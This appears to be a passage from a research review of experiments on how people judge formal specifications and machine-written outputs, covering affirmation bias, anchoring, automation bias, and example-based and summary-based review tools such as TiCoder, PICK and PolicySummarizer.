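Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, but always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Most of the participants' judgments were correct for valid specifications but incorrect for specifications that allowed losing plans. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may look for one plan that meets the specification and wins, and stop when they find it. This is a sensible way to check that winning is possible, but other plans that meet the specification could still lose.

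Some participants saw a specification as a raw formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Participants said afterwards that they preferred the English text. As with the programmers' comments, people liked a more readable version but did not judge it more accurately.

People who knew formal methods did slightly better. Siu and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with the field and lowered the rating of anyone whose explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as taking everyday arithmetic for formal logic. However, the 13 people who still had high ratings were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

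Siu and colleagues cite similar results from the 1990s, when Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often relied on habits from ordinary language instead of logic. One such habit was to treat a case as relevant to a rule because it contained the same words. The programmers who matched clauses with the description decades later may have been prone to the same mistake.

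The capture-the-flag task differs from ordinary approval because most participants had just learned the notation, and they had to imagine all the plans a specification allows on a particular map. The overall 45% is therefore a poor estimate for a trained approver. The difference between valid and invalid specifications is more useful, but another experiment at the same laboratory did not reproduce it.

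### Drawing examples before answering

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to produce examples first. They recruited 55 people for a game in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to red ones. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

One group only had to say whether a specification was valid. The other two first had to draw routes that met the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software checked every route and rejected those that broke the specification.

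| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in the earlier experiment was 45%, but participants there chose among three answers instead of two, which could account for much of the apparent improvement. Drawing routes took almost twice as long and produced no significant gain.

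This does not rule out a useful gain. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, the groups had about 13 to 15 members each. With scores this spread out, a difference between two groups had to exceed about 11 percentage points to be significant. The study also lasted only one session, while the classroom research that inspired it usually covers a semester or more.

The routes participants drew show why the exercise may have had so little effect. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to meet. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They had understood the formula well enough to find permitted routes, but had drawn only winning ones. Some people who gave the right answer did so for the wrong reason, having drawn a losing route that the specification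 did not allow.

One participant took a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If the specification left it no way to get caught, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues recommend further work on training people to find such cases and on software that generates them.

This experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, and so no evidence of affirmation bias. Each person judged only ten specifications, so the study may have been too small to detect the bias. The drawing rules may also have counteracted it, because two of the groups had to draw three routes to accept a specification but only one to reject it. People in every group were again about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

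### A weak draft that experts graded "strong"

Experts who take their time can still miss a weak specification. The common-elements draft with `==>` comes from *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024). Two of the researchers graded specifications by hand as strong, weak or wrong, so they were looking for weakness, and they had the task descriptions and tests to compare with. Of 114 specifications GPT-4 produced with their best prompt, they graded 103 as strong.

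Besides the common-elements draft, Lahiri's automated check found at least two more specifications that deserved a lower grade. One, for a method that returns the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [2, 5, 9] the right answer is 7, but the specification would also accept 100. The other, for a method that removes the elements of one list from another, had the same fault as the common-elements draft. There may have been more, because Lahiri's prototype could check fewer than half of the specifications in the collection.

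Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, used a newer tool to check a larger set. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The tool shows that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same result. It shows that a specification is weak by altering the method's code and finding a version that still passes verification but gives a different result. Among 218 methods from the collection, 20 had the wrong grade by this definition, and in 19 of these the graders had called a weak specification strong.

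Some of those 19 may not have been mistakes, because the graders were judging whether a specification matched its task. Even the faithful common-elements specification would be weak by Silva and colleagues' definition, because it leaves the order of the elements open. A specification that allows only one output counts as strong under that definition, even if the output is wrong. The graders also called most specifications strong, so most of their errors were bound to be weak specifications called strong, even without any bias towards approval.

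The studies show that both programmers and experts can read a wrong specification closely and still approve it, and that their confidence is little help in spotting the error. They do not provide a miss rate for weak specifications. The graders' 19 disputed grades would have to be compared with the total number of weak specifications they saw, and some of the wrong answers in the capture-the-flag study were rejections for the wrong reason. The only clear figure, 51%, is for unsound postconditions, which later verification is more likely to expose than weak ones.

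## Anchoring and automation bias in the approver

Programmers accepted about half of the wrong postconditions they saw, and two biases may help explain why. Anchoring is the influence of a first value or draft on a later judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Experiments with code reviewers and doctors show that a machine's advice affects where people look and what they conclude. But in two experiments that varied only what reviewers believed about the source of some code, they did not trust the code more when they thought a model had written it.

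### What each bias predicts

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

The original anchoring finding concerned numbers, so applying it to a draft specification goes beyond that finding. The draft probably leads an approver to think mainly about its clauses and less about what else the request requires. For example, both lines of the weak common-elements draft state something the requester wants, so an approver can confirm each one without asking whether the result must contain all the common elements.

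In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished two kinds of error. People may follow a machine's wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. An approver makes the first kind of error by accepting a wrong clause because a capable model wrote it, and the second by skipping the `requires` lines because the automatic checks found nothing wrong with them.

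Anchoring and automation bias both lead people to accept wrong drafts, so a high miss rate isn't enough to determine which one caused it. A colleague's draft should anchor an approver as strongly as a model's, but automation bias depends on the approver believing that a machine wrote the draft. Anchoring should also make missing clauses harder to notice than wrong ones, because a wrong clause is there to read.

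### Code reviewers who start from a machine's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how a machine-written review affects the person who reviews the code next. They seeded 48 issues into 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, a third starting from a ChatGPT review they could edit and extend, and a third starting from a review that listed every seeded issue, which the researchers had prepared but presented as machine-written.

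| | No machine review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every seeded issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded issues in the review they started from (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Seeded issues in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in their final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that all reviewers together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the seeded issues than those who worked alone. If they had kept the 42% that ChatGPT supplied and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached about 71%. This estimate is rough because the issues ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people. One issue it missed was a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The extra issues in the longer reviews were mostly minor.

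The developers also concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had marked. Each commented on about as many lines as a developer working without ChatGPT, but their choices overlapped more. Where two approvals are required, as in PDD Kit, and both approvers start from the same list of warnings, the second will probably look where the first did and add less than a second independent reader would.

These results fit anchoring, but there are other explanations. Developers took about as long with a machine review as without one and spent part of that time reading its comments, so they may have had less time to search for other issues. Automation bias could also explain the results, since developers knew that a machine wrote the review and no group received the same review under a person's name.

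The experiment most closely resembles giving an approver a draft with a list of automatic warnings, because ChatGPT's review accompanied the code. When a model drafts a specification, the approver is reviewing the model's output.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments show more directly what happens when a model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

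Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about twice that much. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

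The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference is hard to interpret. Wrong advice may have made physicians do worse than they would have done alone, or they may only have missed the benefit of good advice. Similarly, when an approver accepts a wrong draft, the draft may have caused the mistake, or the approver might have made the same mistake without it.

Experience gives some protection against automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and about 20% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. Another study in the review found that readers' accuracy also fell when the AI missed a cancer. A missed cancer resembles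 a clause missing from a drafted specification, since the machine's output gives the reader nothing to disagree with. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses.

To find out whether advice makes people abandon a right answer, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, then let them change their answers after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer.

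Physicians abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 other cases. This difference doesn't prove that the citations caused the reversals, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, and those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

Amazon's Bedrock shows approvers similar support for a rule when it links the rule to a passage in the source document. The handbook's sentence about parental leave, for example, seems to support the draft rule, so seeing the two side by side could make an approver more confident without revealing that the rule is too weak.

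### When only the stated source changes

In the experiments described so far, people knew that their advice came from a machine. Two recent experiments isolated the effect of that knowledge by showing people the same code and changing only what they were told about its source. Neither found that people checked less or accepted more when they believed a model had written the code.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. Language models had written all the fixes. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two, then let them reconsider. The results cover 79 master's students and 14 professionals.

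Participants switched to the other fix in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when told that a model had written their choice, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when told that a person had. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but with so few cases, only a large effect would be detectable. In 73% of their explanations, participants did not comment on the source.

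This result is the opposite of what automation bias predicts, but the participants' situation differed from an approver's. They studied both fixes before learning the supposed source, so the label could not affect how carefully they read. They also had an alternative that they believed a person had written, whereas an approver usually has one draft, and rejecting it means more work for somebody. The experiment included no fixes with known errors, so it did not measure how often people accept a wrong fix.

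In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers marked some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given part with the mark, and others saw it without.

Participants looked at marked code for longer, by up to 60% for one complex part. The length of their eye movements did not change, which suggests that they read no more closely, although many said they had been more thorough. The mark also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used this prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with it. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so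 it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in the marked code and paid more attention to its style. An approver with the same expectation could spend a long time on a draft without testing its logic.

These sessions were short, and the label came with no record of how reliable the tool was. Someone who has approved a hundred good drafts from the same model may check the next one less carefully than a participant who sees the name of an unfamiliar tool.

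### An experiment to separate the causes

Automation bias probably does not explain the capture-the-flag results, because Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as constraints on a team's plans, not as a model's drafts. Affirmation bias fits the results better because it does not depend on who or what wrote the specification. Anchoring is also possible, since participants saw each specification without first writing their own.

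Kaufman and Murali used only postconditions written by models, and no group saw the same ones attributed to a colleague. The results therefore can't show whether participants trusted the model too much or found the faults hard to see.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying both the stated source and the order of the work:

1. Researchers prepare a set of requests and several drafts for each. Some drafts are faithful, some lack a clause and some contain a wrong one.
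2. They tell a random half of the participants that a colleague wrote the drafts, and the other half that a language model did.
3. Within each half, they ask a random half to write their own specification before they see the draft. The others review the draft straight away.
4. All participants accept or reject drafts from the same set. The researchers record the time they take, the wrong drafts they accept and the faithful drafts they reject.

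Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause | Effect of naming a model as the source | Effect of writing first | Judgement of faithful drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | None | Fewer misses, especially of missing clauses | Little change |
| Automation bias | More misses and less time spent checking | A smaller difference between the two stated sources | More acceptances when the source is a model |
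| Affirmation bias | None | Little change | Few rejections under either label |
| Difficulty | None | Little change, and participants' own specifications have similar faults | Many wrong rejections as well |

The result would probably reflect several causes at once. People who write their own specification before reviewing the draft also spend more time thinking about the request, and that alone might reduce the number of errors they miss. To test this, another group could spend the same time restating the request in plain language before reviewing the draft. If this group did as well as those who wrote a specification, the benefit would come from studying the request rather than writing the formula.

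The specifications participants write before seeing a draft would also show how often authors make mistakes on the same requests, so researchers could compare authorship and approval directly.

Such an experiment would need about 390 judgements of wrong drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 51% to 41%. With five wrong drafts per person, that means at least 156 people, nearly twice as many as Kaufman and Murali surveyed. More would be needed in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Writing specifications also takes longer than judging them.

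Iannone and colleagues varied the stated source, and a medical trial varied whether people saw a model's answer before or after giving their own. None of the experiments described here varied both, and neither of these two studies used specifications.

### Countermeasures

#### Answering before seeing the draft

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious remedy for anchoring, having people form their own view first, with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's answers and having the chance to revise their own. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

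On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. This doesn't show that anchoring is harmless, because the model alone scored 87% and physicians without it scored 75%, so being drawn towards its answers would usually have helped them. Testing whether answering first protects people requires cases in which the model is wrong. Chanda and colleagues had such cases, and physicians who answered first still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. But nobody in that study saw the model's answer first, so the number might have been higher if they had.

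In the study by Everett and colleagues, having the physician answer first created another problem, because the physician's answer influenced the model. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answer. A model asked for a second opinion on a specification may therefore repeat the author's mistake. It is safer to have the model write its own version from the request alone and then compare the two, much as claimcheck hides the request from the model that explains the formula.

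#### Explanations, training and warnings

Explanations have done little to prevent mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove this effect. Comments on postconditions did not help programmers either.

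Training is also not enough by itself, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse with the altered recommendations. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse, because all of the participants were trained. Sánchez notes that teaching people about their biases has had inconsistent results in reducing diagnostic errors, and that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to these errors as biases do. An approver who misunderstands an operator such as "until" will miss errors in its use, even if they are alert to automation bias.

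The evidence that labels and warnings help is also weak. The AI label in Khojah and colleagues' experiment led people to look for longer, but there was no evidence that they read more closely. Everett and colleagues reminded physicians in both groups that the model could make mistakes, so they could not measure the reminder's effect.

#### Showing machine comments last

Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers should submit their own comments before they see the machine's. They did not test this order, but it follows from their results. Developers working alone looked at a wider range of lines, and ChatGPT's comments could then have added the issues they missed. For a specification, the approver would read the request and the draft and record any doubts before opening the list of automatic warnings. The draft itself could still act as an anchor. To reduce that effect, the approver could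 note what the request requires before opening the draft. For the common-elements request, even a brief note that the result must include every common element would give the approver something to look for in the weak draft.

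## Review tasks that replace reading the formula

An approver can judge a draft without reading its formula by judging examples of what it allows, reading a summary that software calculates from it, or writing down part of the answer before seeing the draft. Experiments support the first two tasks, though none used preconditions and postconditions. The evidence for the third is less direct.

### Judging examples

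#### How TiCoder chooses its questions

TiCoder, which Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), helps people choose between programs, but its method also suits specifications. It replaces one large judgement with several small ones:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output, which may be wrong.
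2. The tool runs every test on every candidate and counts how many candidates pass and how many fail.
3. It scores each test by dividing the smaller count by the larger, and asks the user about the test with the highest score.
4. The user answers "yes" if the proposed output is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "undefined" if the function should never receive that input.
5. After a "yes", the tool discards the candidates that fail the test. After a "no", it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
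6. The tool repeats this until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. The user gets the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is min(p, f) / max(p, f). If ten candidates split five and five, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If they split nine and one, the score is 1/9, and one of the two answers would remove only one candidate. A test that all ten pass scores 0.

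Lahiri gives a sample dialogue for the request "find the shared elements from two lists", which does not specify how to handle repeated elements. The user approves [2, 3] as the output for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], then rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Based on the rejection, the tool discards every program that keeps repeats.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that calculates the proportion of zeros in a list. The test with the highest score proposed 0 as the answer for an empty list. Of 80 different candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score excludes crashes, so it was 8/11, or about 0.73. But the reference program also fails on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which eliminated no candidates. That answer would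 be more useful if the candidates were specifications, because it would show that the precondition should exclude empty lists. Missing input conditions are a common fault in drafts that have passed automatic checks.

#### Asking about an empty list

A tool can use the same score for specifications by counting how many drafts accept a proposed output and how many reject it. Suppose a model has written five postconditions for the common-elements request. Two are the weak version with `==>`, two are faithful, and one wrongly requires increasing order.

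| Question | Drafts that accept | Drafts that reject | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is [2] acceptable for [1, 2] and [2, 3]? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Is [ ] acceptable for [1, 2] and [2, 3]? | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Is [5, 4] acceptable for [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]? | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The tool would ask about the empty list. The requester can see that 2 is in both lists and answers "no", which removes both weak drafts. If the tool then asks about [5, 4], a "yes" removes the draft that requires increasing order, and only the faithful drafts remain.

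This works because the drafts differ. If all five had the weak `==>`, all five would accept the empty list, the question would score 0, and there would be no reason to ask it. A tool can avoid this problem by building questions from a single draft. It can alter a correct output and show the approver any altered versions that the draft still accepts, such as the empty list. To find a draft that is too strong, it also has to show outputs that the draft rejects, such as [5, 4]. Bedrock's scenario review shows only situations that the draft allows.

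#### The study of 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and universities, who each did three short Python tasks. For each task they saw up to five programs, one correct and the others containing mistakes GPT-3.5 had made. They had to say which program, if any, was correct.

Each participant did three tasks. One had no tests. In another, the participant approved or rejected the proposed outputs of two tests before seeing the programs. In the remaining task, the tool hid the outputs of the two tests, and the participant had to write them. The tool removed any program inconsistent with the participant's answers.

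| | No tests | Approve or reject an output | Write the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the differences in time were not, probably because having fewer programs to read offset the time participants spent answering the questions. Participants also reported a significantly lower mental load with either kind of test.

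The researchers chose tests that each exposed one or two of the wrong programs, so correct answers always shortened the list. Tests in ordinary use may be less helpful. But the shorter list can't explain the whole improvement, since guessing among three programs instead of five would raise accuracy only from 20% to 33%.

#### Approving an output compared with writing one

The two versions of TiCoder allow a small comparison of approval and authorship, because participants either approved somebody else's answer or wrote their own for the same input. Approval did better, at 84% compared with 64%, but the difference was not significant. Each figure is based on about 15 answers, so the difference is about three answers.

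The individual mistakes are more informative. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it. When the tool hid the output, half of the participants wrote 3, apparently because they overlooked that the count starts at 0.

The proposed output happened to be right, so the people who approved it got the right result whether or not they had understood the request. Some of them might have written 3 if they had worked alone. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if it had been proposed. Approving an output may therefore hide a misunderstanding that writing one would reveal.

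Another task did include wrong outputs. In one test, the proposed output was that "Hello_world" consists of two lowercase words joined by an underscore. Every approver rejected it, while one of the five people who wrote the answer themselves got it wrong. This is weak evidence about how well approvers catch subtler errors, because the capital letter is easy to see and, when the only possible outputs are true and false, rejecting one is the same as writing the other.

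A correct written output gives the tool more information than a yes-or-no answer. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder with a program that always answered correctly in place of a person. On the HumanEval exercises, GPT-4's top-ranked program was right 61% of the time without questions. One yes-or-no answer raised this to 76%, and one written output raised it to 81%. In the study with people, mistakes in the written outputs may have cancelled out this advantage.

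In either version, a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, because it takes every answer as correct. A review tool could instead show the approver where their answer and the draft disagree. If the approver writes 3 and the draft requires 0, the approver can reread the request before deciding which is right.

#### Choosing between formulas by example

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested the same idea on formal languages. Their tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas and shows the user pairs of examples to accept or reject. It normally removes a candidate only after two answers count against it, so one mistaken answer does not eliminate the right formula. In pilot tests where one answer was enough to remove a candidate, many participants eliminated all of them.

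The experiments covered regular expressions (patterns that describe allowed text) and access policies (rules for who may do what with which files or equipment). Some participants chose from a list of four candidate formulas. Others judged examples, with the list either visible or hidden. Each group had 50 people with programming experience.

| Task | Read the candidates | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
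|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b with a rule about positions | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access policy for accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access policy for grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access policy for IT equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples did better on every task, and on five of the seven the improvement was significant for at least one of the two groups. Also showing them the formulas made no significant difference.

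The calendar task resembles being asked to approve a single wrong draft, because the right response was to reject all four candidates. Of the 50 people who read the candidates, 32 chose a wrong one, while about two-thirds of those who judged examples eliminated all four. Even among the 13 readers who said they used regular expressions regularly, none got both this task and the one about a and b right.

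The people who judged examples also made safer mistakes. In the policy tasks, they were two to four times as likely as the readers to end up with no policy. Readers who made mistakes usually accepted a wrong policy. Having no policy is inconvenient, but the user knows to try again. Prasad and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs confirmation.

One study compared approval by example with authorship for linear temporal logic. Fifty people, who were not assumed to know the logic, judged traces for three requirements about coloured lights and ended up with the right formula in 56% of cases. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic wrote formulas for the same requirements and got them right in 43% and 44% of cases.

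This is one of the few comparisons that favour approval over authorship, but it has two weaknesses. Approval had a significant advantage on only one requirement, that the red light be on exactly once. The candidates always included a correct formula, whereas participants in the authorship group had to produce one themselves. The result suggests that people who can't read formal logic may be able to select a correct formula about as reliably as trained people write one, as long as the drafts include one.

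#### Cost and blind spots

Prasad and colleagues did not report how long the judgements took, because online participants may do other things at the same time. Their sessions on policies and temporal logic lasted about half an hour on average, including a tutorial and three problems. PICK also requires a language in which software can calculate how two formulas differ and produce examples. Many Dafny specifications don't meet this requirement.

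Examples can't reveal a problem in a case that none of them covers. Suppose the handbook gives employees on fixed-term contracts different parental leave, but none of the drafts has a variable for contract type. Examples built from those drafts can't show the omission, however many the approver judges. Generating more varied drafts would help, but Lahiri notes that this takes a lot of resources for large programs. The approver may also misjudge an example, especially if they share the model's misreading of the request.

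### Reading a summary calculated from the formal text

Explanations written by a language model did not help programmers judge postconditions, and plain English did not help people judge robot plans. A calculated summary differs from both because software first works out what the rules allow in combination, rather than only translating the formula.

#### How PolicySummarizer works

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool called PolicySummarizer for access policies in cloud services. They give the example of a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics. One rule of the policy allows everybody to read every file. Another denies access to everything except the files in two named groups. To see what the public can read, a person has to combine the permission, the denial and the exception. PolicySummarizer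 does this in four steps:

1. It turns the policy into a logical formula and then into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It extracts a regular expression for the files those requests can reach. The result is exact but often unreadable. For the musician's policy it has more than 4,000 characters.
3. A language model rewrites the expression in a shorter form, here `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`. This covers the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another.
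4. The tool counts the file names that both expressions accept and divides by the number that at least one accepts. If this similarity is below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the long, exact expression instead.

The last step matters because the model sometimes fails badly. In tests on 546 Amazon policies, the model's short version matched the exact one for 497 but had no or almost no overlap with it for 27. An approver who relied on the short version without checking it would have had no warning of those 27 failures.

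PolicySummarizer can also compare two policies and summarize the requests that only one of them allows. This would suit reviewing an automatic repair, where the approver needs to know what the change does.

#### The study of 41 people

Vatsa and colleagues tested the summaries with 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers. In one task, participants worked out what was allowed by a policy with several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage folder. In the other, they compared a policy with a rewritten version and listed which files had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The two versions allowed the same requests, so the right answer to both questions was "none".

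| What participants had to do | Policy text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Give an allowed file outside the reports folder | 71% | 85% |
| List files that became accessible | 44% | 95% |
| List files that became inaccessible | 39% | 93% |

The summary helped most when people compared policies. Most people who read the policy text reported changes that didn't exist, while nearly everyone given the summary saw that the new wording had no effect.

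Everyone did each task first with the policy text and then with the summary, so some of the improvement may come from having seen the task before. Vatsa and colleagues estimated this effect from the question about the reports folder, where wrong answers fell from 12 with the policy text to six with the summary. If practice caused that whole drop and also halved the wrong answers on the hardest question, accuracy there would have risen from 39% to about 70%. It rose to 93%, so practice is unlikely to be the full explanation.

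The average time fell from 147 to 108 seconds for the first task and from 186 to 106 for the comparison. These savings are less certain than the gains in accuracy, because people are usually faster the second time. Calculating the summary took about six seconds per Amazon policy.

The study measured whether people could tell what a policy allows. An approver must also decide whether the requester wanted that. With the summary, all 41 participants correctly listed what the policy allowed, but six failed to name an allowed file outside the reports folder. Some may have copied the summary without working out what it meant.

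#### What a calculated summary can hide

PolicySummarizer currently describes only the files a policy covers. It leaves out who may use them, what those people may do and under what conditions. If a draft covers the right files but grants access to the wrong people, its summary looks the same as a faithful policy's. Vatsa and colleagues say that the method could be extended to these parts.

The similarity score can also hide a serious error. A short version that omits one confidential file may still score almost 1 because it agrees with the exact version on a vast number of other file names. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1 for important reviews. Even then, the guarantee covers only file names up to a maximum length, which was 100 characters in the Amazon tests.

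A similar summary of a postcondition could list every output it allows for a small input. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the three common-elements drafts would give:

| Draft | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|
| Weak (`==>`) | [ ], [2], [3], [2, 3], [3, 2] |
| Faithful | [2, 3], [3, 2] |
| Too strong (increasing order) | [2, 3] |

The weak draft's list includes outputs that are obviously incomplete. The overly strong draft's list omits [3, 2], which an approver would notice only by remembering that the elements may be in any order. The summary covers only one input, so it would not show a fault that affects only lists with repeated elements.

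### Writing something before seeing the draft

An approver can also do a small part of the author's work before opening the draft, so that the draft can't influence what they write. Software can then compare their work with the draft. None of the experiments described here tested whether this lowers the miss rate for specifications, but several findings suggest how to do it.

#### Expected outputs

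The simplest thing to write is a set of right outputs. For the common-elements request, the work might go as follows:

1. The approver chooses a few inputs, including awkward ones such as an empty list, lists with nothing in common and lists with repeated elements.
2. They write the right output for each, and note where more than one output is acceptable.
3. A tool checks that the draft accepts all of these outputs and rejects altered versions of them.
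4. If the draft and the approver disagree, the approver rereads the request before changing either.

The last step would have helped the programmers who wrote 3 as the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6]. A faithful draft rejects 3, and the words "starting from 0" in the request show that the correct answer is 0.

The approver should not assume that a model's draft matches the expected outputs just because the prompt includes them. Fakhoury and colleagues gave GPT-4 all the reference tests for a set of short Python tasks and told it to write programs that pass them. About 19% of its programs still failed. It is also better to keep some expected outputs out of the prompt, because a model can fit its draft to the cases it has seen.

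Writing expected outputs takes little time for short functions. Participants who wrote two outputs in the TiCoder study needed about four minutes for the whole task, including choosing a program. But working out the right output by hand may take much longer for a payroll calculation or a flight controller. The check also covers only the inputs the approver chose. An approver who doesn't think of repeated elements when reading the request probably won't include them in the examples either.

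#### The most important properties

For larger specifications, the approver can write down the few properties that matter most. For common elements, these might be:

- Every element in both lists appears in the result.
- Nothing else appears.
- Nothing appears twice.
- Any order is acceptable.

A person or a model turns the first three into short formulas, and a verifier tries to prove each one from the draft. With the weak draft, the verifier cannot prove that every common element appears. The statement about order permits something instead of requiring it, so it needs a different check. The draft should accept both [4, 5] and [5, 4] when 4 and 5 are the common elements. Without that statement, the draft that demands increasing order would pass, since it meets all the other requirements.

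Properties can cover far more than individual examples. Lahiri describes work on C++ data structures in which one well-chosen property of a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. This makes review more manageable, but somebody has to know which property is important. If a model turns the approver's sentences into formulas, it may repeat the mistake it made in the draft, but the formulas are short enough to check with a few examples.

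#### A second specification

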